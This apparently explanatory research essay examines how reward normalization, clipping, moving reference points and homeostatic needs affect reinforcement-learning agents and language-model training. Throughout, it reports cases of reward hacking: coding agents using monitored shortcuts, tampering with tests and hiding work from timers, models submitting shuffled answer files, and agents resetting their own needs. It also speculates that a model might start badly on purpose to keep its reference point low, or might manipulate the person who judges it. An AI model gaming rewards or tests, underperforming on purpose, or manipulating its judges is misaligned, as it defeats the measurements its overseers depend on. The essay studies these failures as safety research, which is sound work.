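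### Why did some normalizers fail?

One likely reason is that a moving scale doesn't act as a ceiling. The clipped reward is bounded at any moment, but as the model's scores rise, the running mean rises too and the window moves up with it, so an answer that once reached the upper limit may later be only average. A fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce hacking in a separate test, which supports this explanation. Neurons that adapt to the rewards on offer have a similar moving window, so copying them would not by itself protect against reward hacking.

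The balance between reward and penalty may matter just as much. Imagine that scores first run from −5 to 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Later they centre on 15 with the same standard deviation, and the highest reaches 20. If the running mean and standard deviation follow recent scores, one extra point is worth:

| Method | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
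| Moving clip, inside the window | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum–maximum | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Sigmoid, reference at 0 | 0.23 | 0.0000002 |

Fu and colleagues used a β of 0.005 throughout. In this example, the minimum–maximum method is eventually equivalent to using raw scores with a β of 0.125, while dividing by the standard deviation is equivalent to a β of only 0.01. They also found that raising β itself from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Much of the minimum–maximum method's success may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty. Testing this would require adjusting β for each method so that the effective penalties match.

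A third possibility is that the critic, which has to predict rewards, fails. Fu and colleagues found that its errors were much less stable with raw scores than with the sigmoid. Moving statistics also make prediction harder, because the methods that use them lack Pop-Art's output preservation. If the running mean rises by 5 and the standard deviation is 2, the same answer's normalized reward falls 2.5 below what the critic learned to predict. The minimum–maximum method also changes its scaling, but only when a score sets a new minimum or maximum.

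Large rewards probably did not cause harm simply by making the policy's updates too large, because the software rescaled the advantages in each batch, which cancels any overall multiplier. However, this rescaling can't undo the effect of large rewards on the penalty, because the PPO implementation included the penalty in the reward, so both were rescaled together.

Results on a second dataset fit the critic explanation. With PPO, the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter model fell to zero on raw scores, while the sigmoid kept training stable. With another critic-based method, the smaller Gemma model ended at 40% with raw scores and about 74% with the sigmoid. The sigmoid made much less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. With either reward, training was stable for the smaller Gemma model and led to mild hacking in the larger one. The win rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 68% to 52%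 with raw scores and to about 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%).

GRPO's own normalization is a second possible explanation. If four attempts score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference answer, their sigmoid rewards all lie between 0.982 and 0.999. Dividing by the group's standard deviation widens these small gaps again, and the top attempt gets an advantage of 0.91, compared with 1.34 for raw scores. GRPO also keeps the KL penalty separate from the reward, so multiplying every reward by c no longer changes the balance between them.

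### A wrong ranking stays wrong

The sigmoid always rises with the score, so when each answer has one certain score, the best-scoring answer remains the best. If a hack scores 9, the best honest answer 6 and the reference answer 5, the sigmoid gives the hack 0.98 and the honest answer 0.73. What changes is the size of the gap, and whether that helps depends on β. Take a reference model that produces the hack once for every 1,000 honest answers:

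| Reward | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Best policy, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Almost always hacks | Almost always hacks |
| Sigmoid | 1 hack per 81 honest answers | Almost always hacks |
| Ceiling at 6 | 1 hack per 1,000 | 1 hack per 1,000 |

With the β that Fu and colleagues used, the sigmoid would not prevent this hack at the optimum. It probably helped in their experiments because it slows the approach to that optimum and keeps the critic stable. A hard ceiling does better here because it gives the two answers the same reward, so training doesn't favour the hack. But it doesn't discourage the hack either, and it removes the incentive to improve on an honest answer that already reaches the ceiling. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that reshaping a reward can't withstand very aggressive optimization, and recommends combining it with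 limits on how far the policy moves.

Limiting the size of rewards does not by itself prevent reward hacking, as pass/fail rewards show. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a coding agent whose reward depended on whether its code passed a set of tests. Across three benchmarks, the agent passed in an average of 29% of attempts by using shortcuts the team was monitoring for, such as looking up the original fix online. When the team penalized such behaviour during training, the figure fell to 0.6%, and the share of problems solved without a shortcut rose from 40% to 61%. The original reward already had only two possible values, so the improvement came from correcting what it measured. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found 28 coding tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. Across 134 submissions to a public leaderboard, success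 rates on these tasks were 29 percentage points higher than on others of similar difficulty.

Bounding a reward on both sides can help when both too much and too little of something are harmful. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned to satisfy checkable instructions while the quality of its answers fell from 3.98 to 2.16. A bonus for answers that the original model would find likely lowered quality further, to 1.91, and more than tripled the answers' length. Giving the bonus only when likelihood fell within a set range kept quality at 4.01. Quality was 2.16 without the lower limit and 3.51 without the upper limit. However, with both limits, instruction following improved only from 22% to 29%, instead of to 41%.

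### What a floor hides

Limiting the size of penalties can make an agent reckless. For example, an option might gain 0.05 each time but carry a 1% chance of an accident with a reward of −100. The accident lowers the average reward by 1, so taking the option loses 0.95 on average. If the designer clips rewards to between −1 and 1, as in the early Atari agents, the accident lowers the average by only 0.01 and the option appears to gain 0.04. As the agent learns to take the option, its clipped reward rises even though its actual reward falls.

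If a crash is worth −100, a gain of 0.05 justifies a crash risk of at most 0.05%. Clipping the crash's reward to −1 raises that limit to 5%. The agent also no longer has a reason to prefer a scratch worth −1 to the crash. Kwa and colleagues give the similar example of a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses once its rewards are clipped.

The sigmoid has the same flaw. If the safe option scores 0, level with the reference, its sigmoid reward is 0.5. The risky option averages 0.507, because even a catastrophe can't get a reward below 0. The logarithm of the sigmoid avoids this flaw because it levels off for high scores but keeps falling almost in proportion to the score for low ones, so an agent using it would choose the safe option. It did worse than the plain sigmoid in Fu and colleagues' comparison, but the task was writing chat answers, and no answer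 was a hundred times worse than the rest. The result is therefore weak evidence about which reward would be better for an agent that can cause accidents.

### Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

A bound treats every high score alike. Several recent methods instead lower only the scores that seem unreliable, which can change the ranking. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for a reward model that gives a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer:

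adjusted reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

With β at 0.5, a hack that scores 9 with a standard deviation of 2 drops to 5, while an honest answer that scores 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5 drops only to 5.75, so the honest answer now ranks first. The rule comes from assuming that an adversary can lower the scores, subject to a penalty that depends on β. The rule needs a reliable σ, which is hard to get. Designers often estimate σ from the disagreement among a few reward models, and with five models the typical error in σ² is about 71%.

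Yu and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. They treat a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unusual. Subtracting this error from the reward model's score raised accuracy on the school maths problems from 71.5% to 81.1% with 512 answers to choose from. On the harder reasoning tasks it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the least unusual answer gave 22.1%.

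In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change before an answer's advantage changed sign. They give less weight to answers where a small change would be enough. This method had better win rates than rival methods in most of their tests.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents when an agent discounts rewards on which its value estimates or its human raters disagree. The tests used simple simulated worlds and artificial raters, and the method assumes that larger reward errors come with greater uncertainty. That assumption fails when a reward is wrong but uncertainty is low. For example, if a coding agent tampers with its tests, they report an ordinary pass, so there is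 no uncertainty to trigger a discount.

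## Does adapting to past rewards make an agent seek ever more?

A fixed ceiling or sigmoid makes further gains matter less as rewards grow, while a scale that follows past rewards can keep them just as important. The table compares the two kinds of scale for an agent whose reward doubles three times. The fixed curve is r/(r + 10), and the moving range runs from 0 to the best reward so far.

| Reward | Fixed curve | Moving range, on arrival | Moving range, after the 80 |
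|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |

On the fixed curve, the first doubling adds 0.17 and the last adds 0.09. If the risk in each doubling subtracted 0.1, the agent would accept the first two and stop at 40. On the moving range, each new record scores 1 and reduces the previous record's score to 0.5, so going back to the previous record always lowers the agent's score by 0.5, however large the rewards have become.

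A fixed scale can have a maximum without giving less credit for improvements near it. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) scores programs for graphics processors by how close they come to the fastest speed the hardware allows. A program that matches a reference program scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the reference takes 100, cutting the time from 100 to 90 adds 0.06, while cutting it from 60 to 50 adds 0.17. The benchmark's designers may replace the reference program, which would change the speed needed to score 0.5. If the new reference took 80 microseconds, the score of a program that takes 75 would drop from 0.67 to 0.55.

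### Subtracting a moving average

Suppose an agent compares each reward r with a moving average b of its past rewards, and tries to maximize the total of r − b. After each reward, the average changes by

b ← b + α(r − b)

Each r − b is therefore the change in b divided by α. When the agent adds these up over an episode, the intermediate values of b cancel:

sum of (r − b) = (final b − initial b)/α

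With α at 0.1 and b starting at 0, a steady reward of 10 counts as 10, then 9, then 8.1, and so on toward zero, and the total never exceeds 100. Raising the reward to 20 eventually adds another 100, and returning to 10 eventually subtracts it. A reward that grows by 0.1 per step counts as about 1 per step for as long as it keeps growing, because b lags behind it by about 1.

The agent also comes to favor late rewards. An extra point now raises b, which lowers the next comparison by 0.1, the one after by 0.09, and so on. These deductions eventually add up to the whole point unless the episode ends first, so later rewards lose less. Over 50 steps, the comparisons add up to 99.5 for an agent that earns 10 every time. They add up to 130 for an agent that earns nothing for 40 steps and then 20 on each of the last ten, although it has collected only 200 points of reward instead of 500. People show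 a similar preference. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites experiments in which people chose rising payments over other sequences even when this lowered their total income.

Discounting changes the result. In a task that never ends, the discounted total of r − b is

((1 − γ)G − b₀)/(1 − γ + αγ)

where G is the ordinary discounted total of the rewards and b₀ is the initial average. This total rises in a straight line with G, so the agent ranks every policy exactly as it would without the moving average. Each point of reward still leads to later deductions, but discounting shrinks them, and the share of the point that survives is the same whenever the agent earns it. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1, that share is about 9%. The agent might therefore choose less consistently between good and slightly better policies, but it has no new appetite for growth.

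### Subtracting a baseline from the update

Many training methods subtract an average reward only to reduce noise, which doesn't change what the agent learns to prefer. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between an action worth 10 and one worth 12. A standard policy gradient method estimates how fast the average reward rises as the better action becomes more likely. The true rate is 2. From single samples, the method gets 2 × 12 = 24 when the agent picks the better action and −2 × 10 = −20 when it picks the worse one. These estimates average 2 but are very noisy. If the method first subtracts 11 from each reward, both samples give exactly 2.

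Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. Because action probabilities always add up to 1, the baseline pushes some up and others down by amounts that cancel. The baseline's effect on what the agent seeks depends on whether actions are penalized for raising later baselines. They are when the objective itself is made of reward minus baseline (r − b), but ordinary policy gradient and reward centering treat the baseline as given.

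Normalizing whole batches of returns can remove the benefit of improvement. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that if training rescales the returns in each round to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, does not change a standard policy gradient. For example, doubling every return would not change the next update.

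### Goals that lose their appeal

Gershman proposes using adaptation to help an agent choose its own goals. His agent seeks goals that it expects to produce positive prediction errors. If the agent's value estimates stay fixed while it adds up these errors, the discounted total is

V − V̂

where V is the true value of pursuing the goal and V̂ is the agent's current estimate. An agent that has just discovered the way through a maze has a lot to gain from reaching the end. Once it knows the way and has learned what the end is worth, the difference is zero and it looks for another goal. An ordinary agent would stay at the end and keep collecting reward if the task allowed it.

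An agent that cared only about surprise would have no reason to return to a valuable place it knew well. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture that gives weight w to value and 1 − w to expected surprise. When the estimates are accurate, the mixture equals wV, which is ordinary value scaled down. Like the discounted moving average, it shrinks the differences between policies without reordering them. No one has yet turned the proposal into a working algorithm, so it is unknown how well such an agent would choose goals.

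### Simulated habituation

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents that learn from a weighted sum of three quantities: the actual reward, the reward minus what the agent expected from that action, and the reward minus a fixed aspiration level. They searched for the weights and aspiration levels that brought in the most actual reward. In the first tasks, an agent moved around a grid of 49 squares and earned 1 for every step it spent on the square with food. These are the average totals of actual reward:

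| Agent learns from | Food stays in place | Food moves every 1,250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reward | 1,322 | 840 |
| Comparison with expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison with aspiration | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

The aspiration helped mainly by making the agent explore. With an aspiration of 0.9, an empty square counted as −0.9, so the estimated values of visited squares soon fell below those of unvisited ones, which were still 0. This kept the agent moving until it found the food. Without this effect, the agent that learned from actual reward wandered mostly at random.

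Comparisons also helped agents leave when the food moved. In a simpler version with four squares, the ordinary agent learned a value of 100 for staying at the food, compared with 5 for the agent with an aspiration and about 1 for the agent with both comparisons. When the food disappeared, the ordinary agent was slow to unlearn its high estimate, while the others soon looked elsewhere.

A badly chosen aspiration did harm in a larger grid, where the agent went back to the start each time it reached the food. The agent with only an aspiration reduced its estimate of the starting squares' value so often that it began to avoid the food, because eating led back to those squares. From the square next to the food, its learned route took three steps instead of one. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through raised the agent's average total from 132 to 145. Comparing rewards with expectations also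 helped, because an agent that already expected the starting squares to be bad didn't keep reducing its estimate of their value.

Dubey and colleagues then had agents choose repeatedly among ten options. When all ten were nearly equally good, agents with an aspiration earned no more reward than agents without one (about 4,790 in both cases), but their scores were lower once their rewards were compared with that aspiration. The researchers treat this score as a simple stand-in for happiness, so they describe the agents with an aspiration as needlessly dissatisfied.

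When the options kept changing in value, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration by 0.005 at every step. The agent that did this earned 34,610 on average, compared with 32,220 for the ordinary agent and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration. The standard deviations were about 10,000, so this advantage was small relative to the variation. The agent's score after comparing its rewards with the rising aspiration kept falling.

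This is the closest the simulations come to an agent that always wants more, but its aspiration rose on a schedule, regardless of the rewards it received. The rising aspiration also worked by making the agent try other options. An option last tried 100 steps earlier had been judged against an aspiration 0.5 lower, so it looked about 0.5 better than it otherwise would have. This made the agent switch options more readily, but did not strengthen its preference for large rewards over small ones.

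### Wanting less after repetition

In people and animals, adaptation can reduce the pursuit of a reward. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* points out that reinforcement theory predicts that repeated rewards will make the behaviour that earns them more common, while habituation theory predicts that the response to them will weaken. Gershman cites evidence that people who eat a food repeatedly enjoy it less and eat less of it, but also the theory that people who become less sensitive to a drug take more to compensate. The effect of adaptation on reward seeking may therefore depend on whether a larger dose or a different reward is available.

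The effects can also be small. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) describes an experiment in which students put a sticker on an everyday object. Their happiness with it fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale over three days. Evidence that people adapt to repeated noise was inconclusive. Dopamine adaptation also doesn't settle whether agents seek ever more, since the neurons' response to a cue still reflects the size of the reward it predicts.

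### Training against past results

Some training methods deliberately reward an agent for beating its own past results. In *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018), an agent learned to pack items into the smallest possible box. It received +1 if its result beat a chosen percentile of its recent results and −1 if it fell short. The algorithm scored ties +1 or −1 at random so that the agent couldn't keep earning +1 by staying at the same level. A perfect solution always earned +1, so the pressure to improve stopped once the agent reached one.

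A higher bar wasn't always better. With ten items, the agent learned fastest when it had to beat the 75th percentile. A bar at the 90th percentile gave it fewer successes to learn from at first. On larger problems, the 50th percentile produced the best final performance.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) uses a moving range to train a language model that writes and improves machine learning programs. Each task has its own measure of success, and the range of possible scores is often much wider than the range the model currently achieves. A fixed scale would then give clearly different programs almost the same reward. The training system instead sets the top of the range at the best score so far. It sets the bottom below the 16th-best score, by a quarter of the gap between the best and 16th-best scores. Anything lower earns 0, and known limits on the task's scores keep the range from extending too far.

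For example, if the best score is 0.90 and the 16th best is 0.82, the range runs from 0.80 to 0.90. Suppose the best later rises to 0.94 and the 16th best to 0.90, so that the range runs from 0.89 to 0.94. If rewards rise evenly across the range, they change as follows:

| Program's score | Earlier reward | Later reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.94 | – | 1 |

The next step in training cancels much of this change, which might otherwise seem to make the system seek ever more. The system compares 16 programs for the same prompt and weights each in proportion to exp(βr), where r is its reward. It chooses β for each group so that the weights are unequal by a fixed amount. If all the rewards become ten times smaller, β becomes ten times larger and the weights stay the same. So when rewards rise evenly across the range, moving the range matters mainly because every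 program below the bottom of the range gets the same reward of 0.

The pressure to improve comes from comparing programs within a group, where the best gets most of the credit. The model isn't penalized for failing to improve. If all 16 programs matched the record, the model would learn nothing from them, as in GRPO. Frontis-MA1 improved faster with the adaptive range and the new weighting than with an earlier reward design, but that comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

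A relative scale can also make poor results look good. In early experiments on difficult tasks, some models submitted a randomly shuffled copy of the sample answer file. On a range defined by past results, such a submission would earn the full reward if nothing had yet scored higher. *Frontis-MA1* does not attribute this behaviour to the moving range. The researchers added a language model that checks each program before it runs and gives suspected hacks a reward of −0.5.

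### When would an agent lower its own reference point?

An agent that plans ahead could choose its rewards partly for their effect on later comparisons. Whether this helps depends on how the agent normalizes rewards. If it subtracts a moving average b of past rewards and doesn't discount future ones, going without reward for a while brings no advantage, because the normalized reward it loses while b falls equals the normalized reward it gains while b recovers.

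Division is different because it can give an agent that maximizes its score a reason to forgo some rewards. Suppose the score is r/b, with α at 0.5. A steady reward of 10 scores 1 per step. If the agent instead alternates between rewards of 0 and 10, b settles at 3.33 just before each 10, so every 10 scores 3. The agent now averages 1.5 per step, although its actual reward has halved.

A range that expands with each record reward can make a far-sighted agent avoid a larger reward. Suppose an agent reliably earns 10, which is its record, and has one chance to earn 20. The 20 would score 1, just as another 10 would, but every later 10 would score only 0.5. If the agent can't repeat the 20, it does better by turning it down. The moving range in the first table therefore creates an incentive to improve only if the agent can sustain the improvement, or if training compares the new result directly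 with worse ones.

An agent that could change its reference point directly could raise its score more simply, by lowering that point. If the reference point is a subtracted average b and α is 0.1, lowering b by 1 would add 10 points in total while b recovered. Dubey and colleagues' agents couldn't do this because the designer set their aspirations, but their results show what it could lead to. With an aspiration of −0.1, an agent scores 0.1 on every empty square and will probably never find the food.

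Gershman argues that his measure is hard to exploit through self-deception. If the agent made everything rewarding, its expectations would rise to match and the surprises would disappear. If it slowed its learning to prolong the surprises, it would collect less value. But an agent could lower all its value estimates by the same amount. It would still rank its options in the same order and make the same choices, but every goal would look more promising than before. Learning would correct the estimates, so the agent would have to keep lowering them.

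Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a related problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where an AI system can change the person who judges it. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 the first time and +100 after they have changed him. If each action counts according to Bob's view at the time, three such actions total 100, so the system has an incentive to change him. If every action counts according to his initial view, that incentive disappears, but the system may hold him to preferences he would otherwise have outgrown. The same choice arises with a reference point. If each reward is judged by the current reference, a far-sighted agent may have a reason to influence that reference. Judging every reward by the first reference would remove that reason but also prevent adaptation.

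Designers can also let the reference move without rewarding the agent for moving it. *COBALT* (2026) trains a model to revise code and adds a bonus equal to 0.1 times the improvement in the share of tests passed, measured against the best earlier program. If training added up this bonus over a whole attempt, the model could earn more of it by starting with a bad program. COBALT instead trains on partial attempts recorded in advance, so the model can't choose the program it has to beat. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) rewards improvement across a whole sequence of revisions and penalizes a lack of improvement, except when quality has already reached its maximum. This exception removes the pressure to keep changing a finished answer. The model could still benefit from starting badly, depending on how much the rest of the reward favors a good first answer.

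Trained models exploit measures of improvement. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 programs written by a model appeared faster than they were because they moved work to where the timer couldn't measure it. These tricks didn't change the measured speed of the reference program. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of agents' submissions for reward hacking, even though the score had a fixed ceiling.

We therefore don't know whether a trained model would deliberately hold back to keep its reference low. To do so, it would need either to pursue future reward as a goal or to have learned the habit because training credited early failures with later gains. Researchers could test for the habit by training two copies of a model to revise code. For one copy, they would add up the improvement bonus over each whole attempt. They would give the other copy starting programs it can't influence. If the first copy's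 opening programs got worse during training while its final programs stayed good, it would have learned to lower its reference by starting badly.

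## Are rewards that can be satisfied safe from tampering?

A moving reference point can keep an agent wanting more, but an agent can fully meet a need that has a fixed set point. Homeostatic reinforcement learning builds reward out of such needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state h as a list of quantities, such as blood glucose and body temperature, that each have an ideal level. The drive D(h) measures how far the state is from those levels. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

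r = D(h before) − D(h after)

Suppose an animal is 4 units of food short, and its drive is the square of the shortage, or 16. The first unit of food lowers the drive to 9, for a reward of 7. The next three units give rewards of 5, 3 and 1. A fifth unit would overshoot the set point and raise the drive from 0 to 1, for a reward of −1. Food is therefore more rewarding the hungrier the animal is, and eating past the set point is punishing.

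### The cap on total relief

Without discounting, the rewards over T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The intermediate drives cancel. Drive can't be negative, so the total reward can never exceed the starting drive, which is 16 in the example. Getting hungry again doesn't raise this limit, because the animal loses 16 when the shortage grows from 0 back to 4, and eating only regains that amount.

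The cap applies to the total reward, not to how the agent reaches it. An agent that doesn't discount earns as much by starving for most of an episode and eating at the end as by eating at once. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting removes this indifference, because maximizing the discounted reward is then the same as minimizing the discounted sum of drives. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating all four units at once earns 16, while eating them nine steps later earns 6.2.

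The cap also requires the reward to be computed from the need itself. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much an outcome will reduce a need, because digestion is too slow. This would explain why animals work for saccharin, which has no calories. It would also explain why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to press a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Under this rule, saccharin that tastes like one unit of food gives the hungry animal a reward of 7. The animal is still 4 units short, so the next taste gives another 7, and the total has no limit unless the animal learns to correct its estimate.

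Researchers still define reward as a reduction in the agent's own drive, as in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), where some of the simulated agents can also observe a partner's internal state.

### Why satiable rewards might be safer

An agent that earns a point for every piece of food always gains from one more, so it could gain a great deal by seizing all the food. An agent with a set point gains nothing from more food once it is full. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that bounded objectives limit how much an agent can gain by optimizing, which weakens its incentive for extreme actions. Having several needs should help too, since no amount of food makes up for a lack of water.

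Beren Millidge's *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022) proposes extending this to goals that have no natural set point by wrapping any reward in a negative feedback loop. The better an agent does on one goal, the less reward it gets for pursuing that goal further, until another goal is worth more or the reward turns negative. Millidge acknowledges that designers would have to tune the loop carefully. He gives obesity as an example of a loop failing when rich food becomes plentiful, whereas thirst seems well tuned, since people hardly ever harm themselves by drinking too much water. Preferences that change with need are also inconsistent over time. A trader could exploit this by buying food cheaply from an agent that has just eaten, but would have to wait until the agent got hungry to sell it back at a higher price.

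A trained policy usually suits one fixed reward, so changing the reward doesn't immediately change the behaviour. Animals seem to adapt faster. When they lack salt for the first time, they at once seek out salty water that they used to avoid. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* proposes learning a separate value for each basic reward and adding the values up with adjustable weights. If an option is worth 6 in food and 2 in water, weights of 1 give it a total value of 8. Lowering the food weight to 0.1 after a meal, while the water weight stays at 1, reduces the total to 2.6 with no new learning. The sum is exact as long as all the values describe the same policy. Simple controllers outside the learner would set the weights, as the hypothalamus appears to do in the brain. Designers could use the same controls to correct a system's goals.

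A satiable goal can still justify a lot of effort. An agent that is 99% sure it has met its target gains a little from becoming 99.9% sure, and it may work hard for that gain if nothing else competes for its effort. Needs that return after being satisfied also give a far-sighted agent a reason to secure future supplies. The agent may also be able to change the feedback loop that limits its rewards. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* concedes that many people would probably remove their own loops if they could, to have pleasure without building up tolerance. The argument for bounded rewards therefore doesn't settle what happens when an agent can modify its own needs.

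### Can agents keep a need in balance?

Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds to test whether agents can stop when they have enough. In one, food simply earns points. In others, the agent loses points whenever its level of food, or of food and water, is too low or too high. These are average scores on maps that changed from episode to episode:

| Task | Random actions | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
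|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The best of the trained agents used DQN, the method from the early Atari system. They collected food about as well as the handwritten rules but did no better than chance when they had to regulate it. Keeping the same map throughout raised the best score for regulating food only to −73. These averages don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little, so they aren't evidence of runaway eating, but they suggest that a bounded objective can be harder to learn than an unbounded one. The language model had only one run per task.

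In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map and had two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, regulate needs through text alone. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, and the level then moved up or down at random. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed. If the level was more than 10 away from its target, the model lost 10 times that distance.

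Both models mostly succeeded with one need. With two independent needs, they often did well for tens of steps and then let the level of one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its consumption of one resource until it was taking 325 units in a single step, when the level was already about 11,000 above the target. That step earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000.

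Nothing in these tasks rewarded such behaviour, and the models' weights didn't change during the runs. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, as one explanation, that the models increasingly continued the pattern of their own recent actions and gave less weight to the instructions. Each model had only ten runs per task, and both are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But they show that a penalty for excess restrains a system only if the system's behaviour responds to it.

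### An agent that can reset its needs

None of these agents could tamper with its needs. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) added an action that let agents do so and tested it in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns up to 1 point, and slightly less the longer the agent takes.

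The agent also has three needs: to explore, to grasp things and to open doors. Each is at 0.5 when an episode begins and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. A view the agent hasn't seen before in that episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up the key and opening the door lower the other two by up to 1. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at

3 × 0.5² = 0.75

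This is the most that relief can add to the agent's total in any episode, with or without discounting.

One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In some runs, it reset all three needs to zero, which is tampering with the reward function's input. Using it on the first step earns the full 0.75, but later resets gain little. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps. This growth reduces the agent's total reward by 0.03, and another reset only restores that 0.03.

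Metoyer trained agents with PPO for two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes towards the end of training:

| Task | Growth per step | Advantage normalization | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
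| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it.

### A failure of learning

The agents would have earned more by solving the task. An episode that ends without success can't return more than 0.75. An agent that resets its needs at once and then takes 17 steps to the goal earns 0.75 plus about 0.82 for the task after discounting, less a few hundredths for needs that grow back. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task at the growth rates used with the reset, and the best solution he found for each layout returned at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents averaged about 0.7.

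The cap alone doesn't guarantee this result, because each step reduces the return more when needs grow quickly. At a growth rate of 1/20, which he never combined with the reset, the shortest route to the goal in DoorKey returned no more than 0.75 on 35 of the 200 layouts. A route on which the agent also dropped the key and picked it up again still exceeded the cap on all of them.

The best policy does tamper. On a simplified grid, it used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal. The reset improved its total by only 0.012 at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one, yet it stopped nearly all the real agents from learning the task.

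The failed agents behaved almost at random rather than pressing the reset compulsively. In the four DoorKey settings, they typically used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent that picks among its seven actions with equal probability. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, usually early in training. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before their success rate fell.

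Metoyer suggests an explanation that he hasn't tested. An agent acting at random uses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which keeps its needs low and already earns it most of the available relief. It can easily learn from the remaining reward when to press the reset, but the rare reward for reaching the goal is hard to pick out among the many small rewards.

Squaring the needs makes the problem worse. An agent whose need to grasp is at 0.5 earns about 0.25 for picking up the key. In the failed agents, a typical need was around 0.1, so the key earned only about 0.01. Frequent resets therefore removed most of the reward that guided other agents towards the door. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no needs, which never received these rewards, solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with resettable needs solved it in only 1 of 20.

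Charging for the reset restored learning in DoorKey, the only task where Metoyer tried it:

| Cost per use | Runs solved | Share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On the simplified grid, an ideal agent would stop using the reset if each press carried a penalty of just over 0.011. For an agent that presses at random 91 times per episode, a penalty of 0.01 adds up to 0.91, while one of 0.1 adds up to 9.1, far more than the task is worth. Learning was still slower with the 0.1 penalty than without the reset, with an average success rate over the whole of training of 60% compared with 90%.

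### Normalization and the predictions that failed

PPO commonly normalizes advantages within each batch, much as GRPO does within a group. In DoorKey, agents trained on the task reward alone solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with this normalization and in none without it.

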